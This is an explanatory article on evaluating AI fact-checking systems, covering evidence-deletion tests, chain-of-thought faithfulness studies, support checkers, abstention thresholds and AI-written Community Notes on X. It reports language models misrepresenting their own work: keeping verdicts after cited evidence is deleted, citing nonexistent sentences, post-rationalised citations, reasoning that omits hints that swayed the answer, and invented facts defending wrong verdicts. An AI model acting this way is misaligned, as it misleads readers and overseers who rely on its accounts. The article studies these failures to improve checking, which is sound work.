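Some data sets allow a stricter score than a count of correct labels. FEVER, for example, contains 185,445 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia, and annotators marked the sentences that settle each one. The stricter score counts a verdict as correct only if the label is right and the system identified at least one of the marked sentences.

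The difference between accuracy and the strict measure is moderate. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Llama-3.1-8B labeled 83.1% of FEVER claims correctly and scored 76.3% on the strict measure, so about one in twelve of its correct labels came without any of the marked evidence. The gap was nearly 11 points on a set of claims about COVID-19.

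The same principle is harder to apply to the questions and answers in AVeriTeC, the dataset that Pavlíček and colleagues used, because there is no fixed list of sentences to match. A system may find a different page that settles the claim equally well, so whoever designs the score has to decide how closely the evidence must resemble what the annotators found.

A strict score can also be too generous, because a model may cite the right sentence without having used it. The model can produce an answer from its training and then cite a sentence that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation, and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Such a citation may still support its sentence, in which case a reader who opens the source will find nothing wrong.

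### Deleting the evidence

Researchers can test whether a model depends on the evidence it cites by removing that evidence. In Deng and colleagues' test, a model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It labels the claim supported, refuted or "not enough information", and gives the numbers of the sentences that justify the label. A program then deletes those sentences and resubmits the claim with the rest. It does this four times, each time deleting the sentences the model has just cited.

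One FEVER claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and a single sentence in the accompanying text supports it. If that sentence is removed, a model that relies on the evidence should answer "not enough information". Instead, models often kept their verdicts and cited another sentence that didn't support them, or cited nothing. In later rounds, they sometimes cited sentence numbers that didn't exist.

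Deng and colleagues measure the effect of the first deletion with a score called immediate sensitivity:

IS = 1 − a₁/a₀

Here a₀ is the model's accuracy with all the sentences available, and a₁ is its accuracy after the program has deleted the sentences the model cited. Both measure agreement with the original label, supported or refuted. A model that always abstained after the deletion would have an a₁ of zero and an IS of 100%. If the deletion didn't change the model's accuracy, IS would be zero.

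Llama-3.1-8B had an a₀ of 83.08% and an IS of 43.79%, which gives

a₁ = 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379) ≈ 46.7%.

So the model still gave the original label for almost half the claims after the sentences it had given as reasons were removed. The table shows the FEVER results for this model, two further-trained versions of it, and three other models. The last two columns are derived from the published scores.

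| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | IS | Accuracy after one deletion | Accuracy after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama, REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

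The most striking result came from ordinary fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, here claims with their evidence and the correct labels. It raised Llama's accuracy from 83.08% to 96.18%, while IS fell to 10.75%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model had become a much better fact-checker, and would have found no sign of a problem in the strict score either, which was 93.9%.

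Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct answer was "not enough information", so the ordinary training examples apparently never rewarded the model for abstaining. The low IS could therefore reflect a weaker tendency to abstain as well as greater reliance on stored knowledge.

Deng and colleagues propose a training method, REAL, that supplies the missing examples. It trains the model on each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct label, and once with the known evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer. Because annotators often mark only some of the relevant sentences, three other language models first search for more, and the training data includes those that a majority of them identify. The trained model was almost as accurate on FEVER as one fine-tuned in the usual way, and it almost never kept a verdict after the first deletion. Although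 it was trained only on FEVER, its IS was between 92% and 96% on claims about science, climate and COVID-19.

Deng and colleagues' statement that greater dependence on evidence does not reduce performance is roughly true on FEVER but not on the climate claims. REAL labeled 74.9% of the climate claims correctly, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Every abstention counted as an error, so some of REAL's errors may be claims with thin evidence that the model declined to judge.

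The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. The models tested are small or older, and current commercial systems may behave differently. The deleted sentences may also not have been the only good evidence. If another sentence in the text supports the claim, a model is right to keep its verdict, and IS understates how much the model depends on evidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always remove everything relevant.

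Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise a more general objection to tests that alter a model's input. Language models can be so sensitive to wording that removing a comma changes the answer, so a changed verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the original was based on the deleted text. The objection is weaker here because models that were merely confused by the deletions should often have switched between "supported" and "refuted", and they did so in at most 3% of cases on average.

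It is also unclear what the models were relying on when they kept their verdicts. Deng and colleagues attribute the verdicts to stored knowledge. In support, they show that as the evidence disappeared, Llama's internal state generally moved towards its state when given only the claim. But a model given only the claim can rely on the claim's wording as well as on stored knowledge, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the two.

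Even a perfect IS wouldn't prove that a justification was faithful. A model could score close to 100% by learning to check whether the text contains a relevant sentence, abstain if it doesn't, and otherwise answer from memory. A good further test would be to replace the evidence with sentences that contradict it, since a model that used the evidence would have to reverse its verdict.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

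Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not come from that reasoning. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, examined whether it does, using claims from AVeriTeC and the model LLaDA-8B. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order, so researchers can see when it settles on a verdict. It did so within the first few steps, even when the instructions asked for the justification first.

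Devasier then kept the wrong verdict fixed and had the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, the model defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. For example, one true claim said that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence showed that she had been appointed but gave no date. To defend the verdict "refuted", the model wrote that she was confirmed on 26 September.

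However, bad reasoning could lead the model to a wrong verdict. When Devasier supplied these flawed justifications and left only the verdict blank, the model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it had justifications written by people. Forcing the model to write most of the justification before choosing a verdict lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the reasoning changed verdicts that were initially right. These percentages may not apply to models that write from left to right, but they are a reason not to assume that more written reasoning produces a better verdict.

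Two 2023 studies tested more conventional models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on this reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Turpin and colleagues planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

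Planting hints has since become a common test, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version. The researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and another language model judges whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

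*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied a test of this kind to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and the training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints about what the user believed only 53.9% of the time. This is worrying for fact-checking because people often reveal in the question which answer they expect.

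Most readers see only the final answer, which mentions the hint less often than the reasoning does. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are shorter and leave out many things.

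The percentages depend a good deal on how researchers define and detect an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The full title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also states an objection to the test itself, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. As Sun (2026) describes the argument in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a model with limited room to write may give an incomplete account rather than an unfaithful one. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but the reader still cannot check an influence that the account leaves out.

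These experiments add artificial hints to exam questions rather than to claims from the news. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studies more ordinary prompts. Giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each, is one sign of unfaithfulness. In fact-checking, this would mean confirming both that one country has more immigrants than another and that it has fewer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than earlier ones, but not entirely faithful.

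None of these numbers alone measures how faithful a model is. Sun trained models to do better on particular faithfulness tests and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. The tests seem to measure different things, so a developer who reports that a model passed one of them has not shown that the model is faithful in general.

### When human and model reasoning differ

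These experiments examine where a verdict came from, which doesn't determine whether the argument for it is good. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) assessed the quality of models' arguments by comparing them with those of human experts. They used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study it cites. For each claim, an expert reviewer had already explained what was wrong.

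GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B judged the claims and explained their verdicts. To compare the models' reasoning with experts', the researchers had each model read the full study and used only explanations that correctly rejected the claim. They divided these into reasoning paths. Each path starts with facts about the study, such as who took part and what it found, then gives a premise about how the claim misuses those facts, and ends with the name of the fallacy. A model's path matched an expert's if it identified the same fallacy and its content was similar enough.

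When the reasoning paths differed, Ghafoor and colleagues counted the model's path as valid only if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim, and sufficient to justify the verdict.

| Model | Reasoning paths | Matched the expert | Different but valid | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 62.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 70.1% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 75.0% | 13.1% |

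Most of the models' reasoning did not match the experts', but between 77% and 85% of the reasoning paths that differed were valid. In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected that the claim generalised too hastily from the study. The model made the same objection and correctly added that the claim left out relevant evidence. A model's reasoning is therefore not necessarily wrong just because it differs from an expert's.

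The exact shares should be treated with some caution because one researcher did the manual checks alone and knew which model had written each explanation. Those checks changed the shares a lot, particularly for Qwen, where the share of paths that differed from the expert's but were grounded in the study rose from 49.6% to 81.1%. The three models being tested also judged relevance and sufficiency.

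The verdicts are harder to interpret because every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. GPT-5 rejected 85% of the claims when it saw no study, but only 75% when it had the full study and detailed instructions. The figures for Claude were 77% and 45%. The models may have recognised the claims from training or been suspicious of dramatic claims about health. A correct "false" in this test is therefore poor evidence that a model understood the study, and a valid explanation doesn't show that the model based its verdict on the study.

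### Whether a sound argument is enough

If a model gives a sound argument, it may not matter much how it reached the verdict, just as a proof is valid however the mathematician found it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people should treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, which are useful for bringing out assumptions, uncertainties and alternative views. A doctor, for example, could read a model's case for and against several diagnoses before deciding.

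Professional fact-checkers don't always give faithful accounts of their reasoning either. Some of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed found it hard to explain how they reached a verdict, and referred to instinct or years of experience. They also said that a published fact-check doesn't include every research step. The research may be chaotic, but the article has to present the evidence in a logical order. Rejecting a model's argument only because it doesn't record how the model reached its verdict would hold software to a standard that people don't meet.

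This reply seems right about a single verdict when the reader can check every premise and has some idea of what evidence exists. It works less well when the problem is what the argument omits. Suppose a chatbot slightly favours one political party. It could give an argument with true premises for every verdict, but mention missing context more readily when the other party's politicians are speaking. A reader who examined the verdicts one at a time might never notice. Someone would have to compare many verdicts, or know what was influencing them, to find the bias.

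Herrewijnen and colleagues write that explanations should be both faithful and useful, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so they don't think soundness can replace faithfulness. This fits awkwardly with their advice to read explanations as arguments. The two are easiest to reconcile by separating what the reader can check from what the reader has to take on trust. A reader can check a quotation from a public document, but the statement "I searched for contrary evidence and found none" is worthless unless the search took place.

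An argument also has to make errors visible, and better models don't necessarily write arguments that do. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a justification helps a rater tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, because otherwise a rater who accepted every answer from a model that was right 90% of the time would score 0.9. It also gives equal weight to answers the rater would have judged correctly without the justification and answers the rater would have misjudged. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

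The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, and their scores fell short most on wrong answers. Training models to write the kind of answer people prefer seemed to make errors harder to spot, possibly because it made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent. The questions covered maths and general knowledge, and the raters were mostly other language models, so the result may not apply to news claims. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models become more accurate.

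Zhu and colleagues found that rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence didn't help. They got better results only by adding information from outside the original justification. For maths, they compared the justification with the model's other attempts at the same problem, where inconsistencies pointed to errors. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check.

### What checkable reasoning could look like

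Nine of the ten professionals in Warren and colleagues' study mentioned the need to verify a tool's output, and nine mentioned the need to replicate the check. Only three mentioned whether explanations were faithful to the model's inner workings, and opinions on this were divided. Some wanted an explanation they could understand and pass on to readers, even if the tool didn't work that way. An American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

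When a fact-checking system searches the web, the program that runs the search can record the exact query, the time and the results. If the program shows these to readers directly, they don't have to rely on the model's description of what it did. The model still has to explain how the evidence leads to the verdict, and readers can judge that explanation as an argument.

The interviewees' needs suggest what else to include. They wanted to know which search terms a tool had used, which sources it had checked and why it had chosen them. They preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, to news reports about them. They also wanted to see the exact passage or seconds of video on which the verdict depended.

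Several fact-checkers found numerical confidence scores unhelpful. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A Polish fact-checker wanted the reason for the doubt instead, for instance that the only report with the necessary data came from a scientist who had often had to retract papers. How much detail to give also depends on the verdict. For a false claim, fact-checkers like to explain where the falsehood came from. A misleading claim needs the missing context, and for an unproven claim, some set out all the available evidence and let readers decide.

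For Paul Ryan's statement about Miller and Anheuser-Busch, which Quelle and Bovet's system wrongly called false, such a record might look like this.

| Part of the record | What it would contain | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Both companies were no longer American in September 2014 | The model, for the reader to compare with the original |
| Searches | One, for "Miller Brewing current ownership and headquarters" | The program |
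| Evidence | The passages used, with links and dates | The program copies the passages that the model selects |
| Argument | Which passage shows who owned each company in 2014 | The model |
| Gaps | No search for Anheuser-Busch, and no evidence on ownership in 2014 | The program for the search, the model for the evidence |

The model could not have filled in the fourth row from what it had found. A well-designed system would then search again or abstain. If it gave a verdict anyway, even a reader who knew nothing about breweries could see what was missing.

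The record should also keep copies of the passages, since a reader who repeats the search a week later may get different pages. Similarly, some of the fact-checkers avoid paid tools because their readers couldn't use them to repeat the check.

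## Checks made before a verdict is published

A record of searches and evidence exposes an error only if the reader examines it. Checks before publication can stop some wrong verdicts from reaching readers at all. Software can compare each sentence with its source, a system can abstain when its confidence is low, and human reviewers can decide what to publish. These checks also hold back some correct verdicts, so their value depends on how many wrong verdicts they stop and how many correct ones.

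### Comparing each sentence with its source

An automatic support checker works much like the program that Vykopal and colleagues used to score citations. It splits an answer into statements, finds the passages most relevant to each, has a model judge whether those passages support the statement, and records the result. Depending on the design, the system can then delete an unsupported sentence, rewrite it, or withhold the whole answer.

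Splitting a text into statements can itself go wrong, because a sentence may mean little outside its context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which can't be checked unless we know what "this" refers to. When they assembled a test for systems that check whether a source supports a statement, they drew on 14 existing collections and discarded about 42% of the examples because a model found the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify without its context.

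*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a claim checker sold by Genstrata, a company that Hobbs and Hinson founded and own shares in. The checker breaks a claim into parts and puts each part, as a closed question, to two commercial models, Readers A and B, which answer with probabilities. Unless both confidently find the claim supported, the checker also asks a general-purpose model, Reader C. A fixed formula combines the answers, starting from even odds and limiting how far each answer can move them. For example, an answer that is four times as likely if the claim is supported as if it is not would move the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the claim is supported. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on it.

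Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven data sets. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing would score about 50%. GauntletScore reached 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. The best published system scored 79.45%, so the two are tied.

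The readers made different kinds of mistake, as a sample of 2,992 claims shows.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The whole system was not significantly better than asking Reader C a single question. Its main advantage over Reader C is that it wrongly rejects fewer supported claims, but it also misses more unsupported ones.

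Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements, of which 15 lack support, roughly the rate that Vykopal and colleagues found for GPT-5. At its average rates on the full benchmark (81.9% and 77.2%), GauntletScore would reject about 12 of the 15 unsupported statements and 15 of the 85 supported ones. The share of unsupported statements among those that passed would be just under 5%, a large improvement on 15%, but more than half of the rejected statements would be supported ones.

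### What the stored readings show

Because the program stores every reading, Hobbs and Hinson could trace verdicts to the stage that decided them. Readers A and B settled 5,911 claims without Reader C and were right on 98.7% of them. They outvoted Reader C on another 175 claims and were right on 144. A rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source did much worse, rejecting 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. The benchmark has about three and a half times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so the rule rejected just under 0.5% of each, which is about as good as rejecting claims at random. Hobbs and Hinson caution that the counts don't give the rule's net effect on the score, which averages the data sets.

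These stages and a second rule, which decided 53 claims, account for about 6,300 verdicts. The paper has no similar breakdown for the other 23,000, most of which involved Reader C. The company also keeps the rules, the prompts and the readers' identities secret. Outsiders can recompute the score from the published labels but can't retrace an individual verdict, which is what the fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted to do.

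GauntletScore trailed Reader A by the most on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted 71% of the supported claims and Reader A accepted 88%. AI agents read a sample of errors and found that GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase or refused to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing, but no person checked their reading. GauntletScore was also weak on one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase heavily. It did best on longer summaries of full news articles, where a single wrong detail can be easy to miss among correct ones. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries of this kind, while Reader A caught 21.

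Small differences in score on LLM-AggreFact mean little, because some of the human labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples, many of them from the benchmark's data sets, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, one specialised checker fell from second place to fifth. They inspected only examples where at least one model disagreed with the label, so they may have missed wrong labels that every model agreed with.

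The test also covers only part of fact-checking. Hobbs and Hinson switched off web search and the weighing of several sources, so the results show how well the system compares a claim with a document. The test doesn't check whether the document is true, so it would not detect that a system had relied on a false page written for chatbots to find.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker is less useful if it tends to miss the same errors that the first model makes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another,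 it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

Those models answered from stored knowledge, and a checker that can read the source may share fewer mistakes. But reading the same evidence doesn't guarantee independence. In an earlier trial by Pavlíček and colleagues, in which one small model filled every role, the multi-role Tribunal gave wrong verdicts on 22 of 100 new claims, and the single judge had also been wrong on all 22.

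Asking more models may not reveal an error they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts contradictions in models' answers as signs of error, and notes that this method fails when models consistently make the same mistake. GauntletScore's results are more encouraging, since Readers A and B were wrong on only 74 of the claims they settled together. But the test used text the system had been given, and the benchmark's labels are public, so the readers could have seen them in training.

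### Answering only above a threshold

A system can also avoid publishing wrong verdicts by abstaining when its confidence score for a verdict is below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of claims that the system answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, shows that it also lowers the error rate among answered claims, provided that the verdicts most likely to be wrong get the lowest scores.

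The table uses invented figures for 1,000 claims.

| Confidence required | Claims answered | Wrong verdicts | Error rate among answers | Right verdicts given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 170 | 17.0% | 0 |
| 65% | 850 | 104 | 12.2% | 84 |
| 80% | 650 | 52 | 8.0% | 232 |
| 90% | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 446 |

Each increase in the threshold gives up more right verdicts for every wrong one it prevents. Going from no threshold to 65% prevents 66 wrong verdicts and gives up 84 right ones. Going from 80% to 90% prevents 36 and gives up 214, which is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does about six times as much harm as a right one does good.

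The best threshold therefore follows from the harm *h* of a wrong verdict and the benefit *b* of a right one. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, and no reader would catch the error, publishing it does more good than harm on average when

pb > (1 − p)h, or p > h / (b + h).

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it should be at least 91% sure, and if it is a hundred times, 99%. The threshold should therefore be higher for a question about a voting deadline than for a rumour about a brewery.

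### Certainty and consistency

A 91% confidence threshold works only if the system is correct about 91% of the time when its confidence is 91%. Models are often overconfident when asked how sure they are. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (January 2026), Wang, Khalid and colleagues proposed calculating confidence from two signals instead.

To measure certainty, the program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to words meaning "true" and words meaning "false" just before it answers. Certainty is the difference between the two, so probabilities of 80% and 15% give 0.65. If the two most likely words point to the same verdict, the program sets certainty to 1. To check consistency, the program has the model explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. Another model then measures how much the explanations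 contradict each other. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model with the right information should mention Canberra in both explanations.

The two scores determine whether and how the system searches for evidence. If both are high, it answers from stored knowledge without searching. If certainty is high but consistency is low, it searches for evidence on the points where the explanations conflict. If only consistency is high, it identifies the missing information and searches for it. If both are low, it begins a longer search in several rounds. The system therefore responds to doubtful claims by searching more rather than abstaining.

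The combined score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.5 percentage points to 12.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims, and from 39.4 to 20.8 for GPT-4o mini on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The remaining gaps are still far too large to distinguish a 91% chance of being right from a 99% chance.

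Verdicts improved too. Wang and colleagues report a gain of up to 15.2% on false claims, from an F1 score of 0.66 for the system most similar to theirs to 0.76. Compared with a higher-scoring system in the same comparison, which reached 0.68, the gain is about 12%.

The method is also poorly suited to a requirement for sources, because its most confident verdicts come from the model's stored knowledge, with no retrieved document to cite. A model that learned a popular misconception in training could repeat it consistently and with high confidence, and the system would then never search.

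*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) warns that a self-check can do harm if it gives wrong answers higher confidence. The paper has models judge their own answers and then answer only the questions they are most confident about. When one small model answered half of a set of school science questions, its error rate was 32% with this method and 46% with a simpler confidence score. The benefit was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When another model answered 80% of those questions, the self-check lowered its error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different simple score did better, at 37.5%.

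### Why "not enough evidence" is unpopular

Models in the tests described earlier rarely abstained, and the usual scoring gives developers little reason to change that. If a correct verdict scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with a 40% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.4 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. A benchmark with a "not enough evidence" label rewards abstention only on the claims that carry that label. In Pavlíček and colleagues' sample, 45 of the 300 claims did, and the larger Qwen model scored lower than the smaller one despite giving fewer wrong verdicts. LLM-AggreFact has no such label, so the seven claims that GauntletScore refused to process counted as "not supported". Subtracting points for wrong verdicts would give developers a reason to let their models abstain.

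Users may discourage abstention as well. Someone who asks whether a rumour is true wants an answer, and may go to another chatbot if the first one doesn't give it. Users could also easily misread an abstention as a hint that the claim is false, or that it has some truth to it. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), a system declined to judge 6 of 95 claims, and three of the six were true and three false. Six claims are very few, but there is no reason to expect an abstention to indicate whether a claim is true. Telling the user what evidence is missing would help, as the fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study wanted.

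How often a model declines to give a verdict depends partly on its developers' choices. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can detect faulty citations, reports that rewording the prompt raised one Claude model's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

### AI-written notes and human raters

A system that can't settle a claim could pass it to a person. On X, people review some AI-written fact-checks whether or not the AI is confident. AI programs have been able to propose Community Notes there since September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included several members of X's Community Notes team, sets out the principle that people and AI can both write notes, but human raters decide which ones to show.

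*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, describes the checks on AI-written notes. An AI writer receives posts that users have questioned and first submits practice notes. At least 95% of its latest 50 must have links that open, at least 98% must not be abusive, and a model must predict that enough of them address the claim without adding opinion. None of these entry checks tests whether a source supports the note. Once a writer passes, contributors rate its notes like any others. A writer whose notes do well may submit more, up to 500 a day.

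X's own program, the Community Writer, has further filters. It can decline to write a note, and on posts with pictures or videos another model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. In June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest feed, submitted notes for 8,981, and had notes displayed on 946. Most of the filtering thus happens before people see a note, and raters reject or leave undecided about nine in ten of the submitted notes. However, the filters mostly predict whether raters will find a note helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true.

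### The three-month field evaluation

The most detailed independent test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker, both researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also co-wrote the 2025 proposal, so they are not entirely disinterested. They ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, drafted it. The program declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find the posts misleading, and on 6.9% for lack of evidence.

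The AI published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI was at a disadvantage because it could write only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the scoring system favours notes with more ratings.

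Individual raters favoured the AI's notes. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher, although the advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes still had a higher average (0.21 against 0.18). A slightly larger share of them would have been displayed (2.4% against 1.9%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

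These results measure approval, and nobody independently checked whether the notes were accurate. Raters credited the AI's notes with good sources more often than human-written notes (58% against 51%). But among ratings that found fault with a note, 24% called it incorrect when the AI wrote it and 23% when a person did. Raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often, in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which chatbots also handle poorly.

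AI writers' share of the notes on X has grown quickly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University identified eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the American think tank R Street, found that raters approved 18.0% of AI notes over seven months, more than double the human rate. This seems to contradict Li and Bakker's figures because R Street compared all notes, while Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts. AI writers receive posts that users have already questioned, which probably raises their approval rate.

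### The cost of waiting

Human review has stopped some bad notes. The Tow Center found AI drafts that described Donald Trump as a private citizen or gave 2021 as the end of his presidency, and raters kept them from being displayed. But a draft can circulate before review is over. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post he later deleted.

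Delay can remove much of a correct note's benefit. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X displays about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites an estimate that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours and has little effect if it appears after 47 hours. Grok's unreviewed answers usually take a few minutes, and X displays notes on very few of the posts that people ask Grok about.

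Part of the problem is a shortage of ratings. X's formula works roughly as if every note began with nine ratings of no helpfulness. If a note has *k* real ratings and *r* is their average support, after adjusting for how generous the raters are and where they stand politically, its score is approximately

score = r × k / (k + 9).

A note's score has to reach 0.40. With 10 ratings, *r* must be at least 0.76, but with 50 ratings 0.47 is enough. This keeps X from publishing a note just because a few of its author's friends liked it, but good notes can also fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that met every main requirement except the score. About a third would qualify if they received more ratings like those they already had.

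Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong on eight measures as that of several notes X has already displayed. In a simulation on past data, this added 35,945 notes, and raters liked them about as much as the notes that only X's system would have displayed. But notes that both systems would publish appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

AI writers can shorten the wait for a first draft. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But every draft needs ratings from volunteers. To limit that work, the Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings.

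### Whether raters check the sources

Human review is a weak safeguard if raters approve whatever sounds plausible, and no study here observed whether raters opened the sources. The indirect evidence is mixed. Wack and colleagues took 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed notes, and asked 382 people how hard each claim would be to check. Posts rated hardest had a 5.0% chance of displaying a note, compared with 9.3% for the easiest. Contributors wrote as many notes on the hard claims, but those notes received fewer ratings, though not significantly more unfavourable ones.

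Wack and colleagues attribute this to laziness, but a rater who skips a note on a difficult claim may be abstaining, which is better than guessing. The study's measure of difficulty is also rough, because two people rating the same post barely agreed. Whatever the reason, human review seems to work least well on the falsehoods most likely to deceive, since people also found the hard claims more believable.

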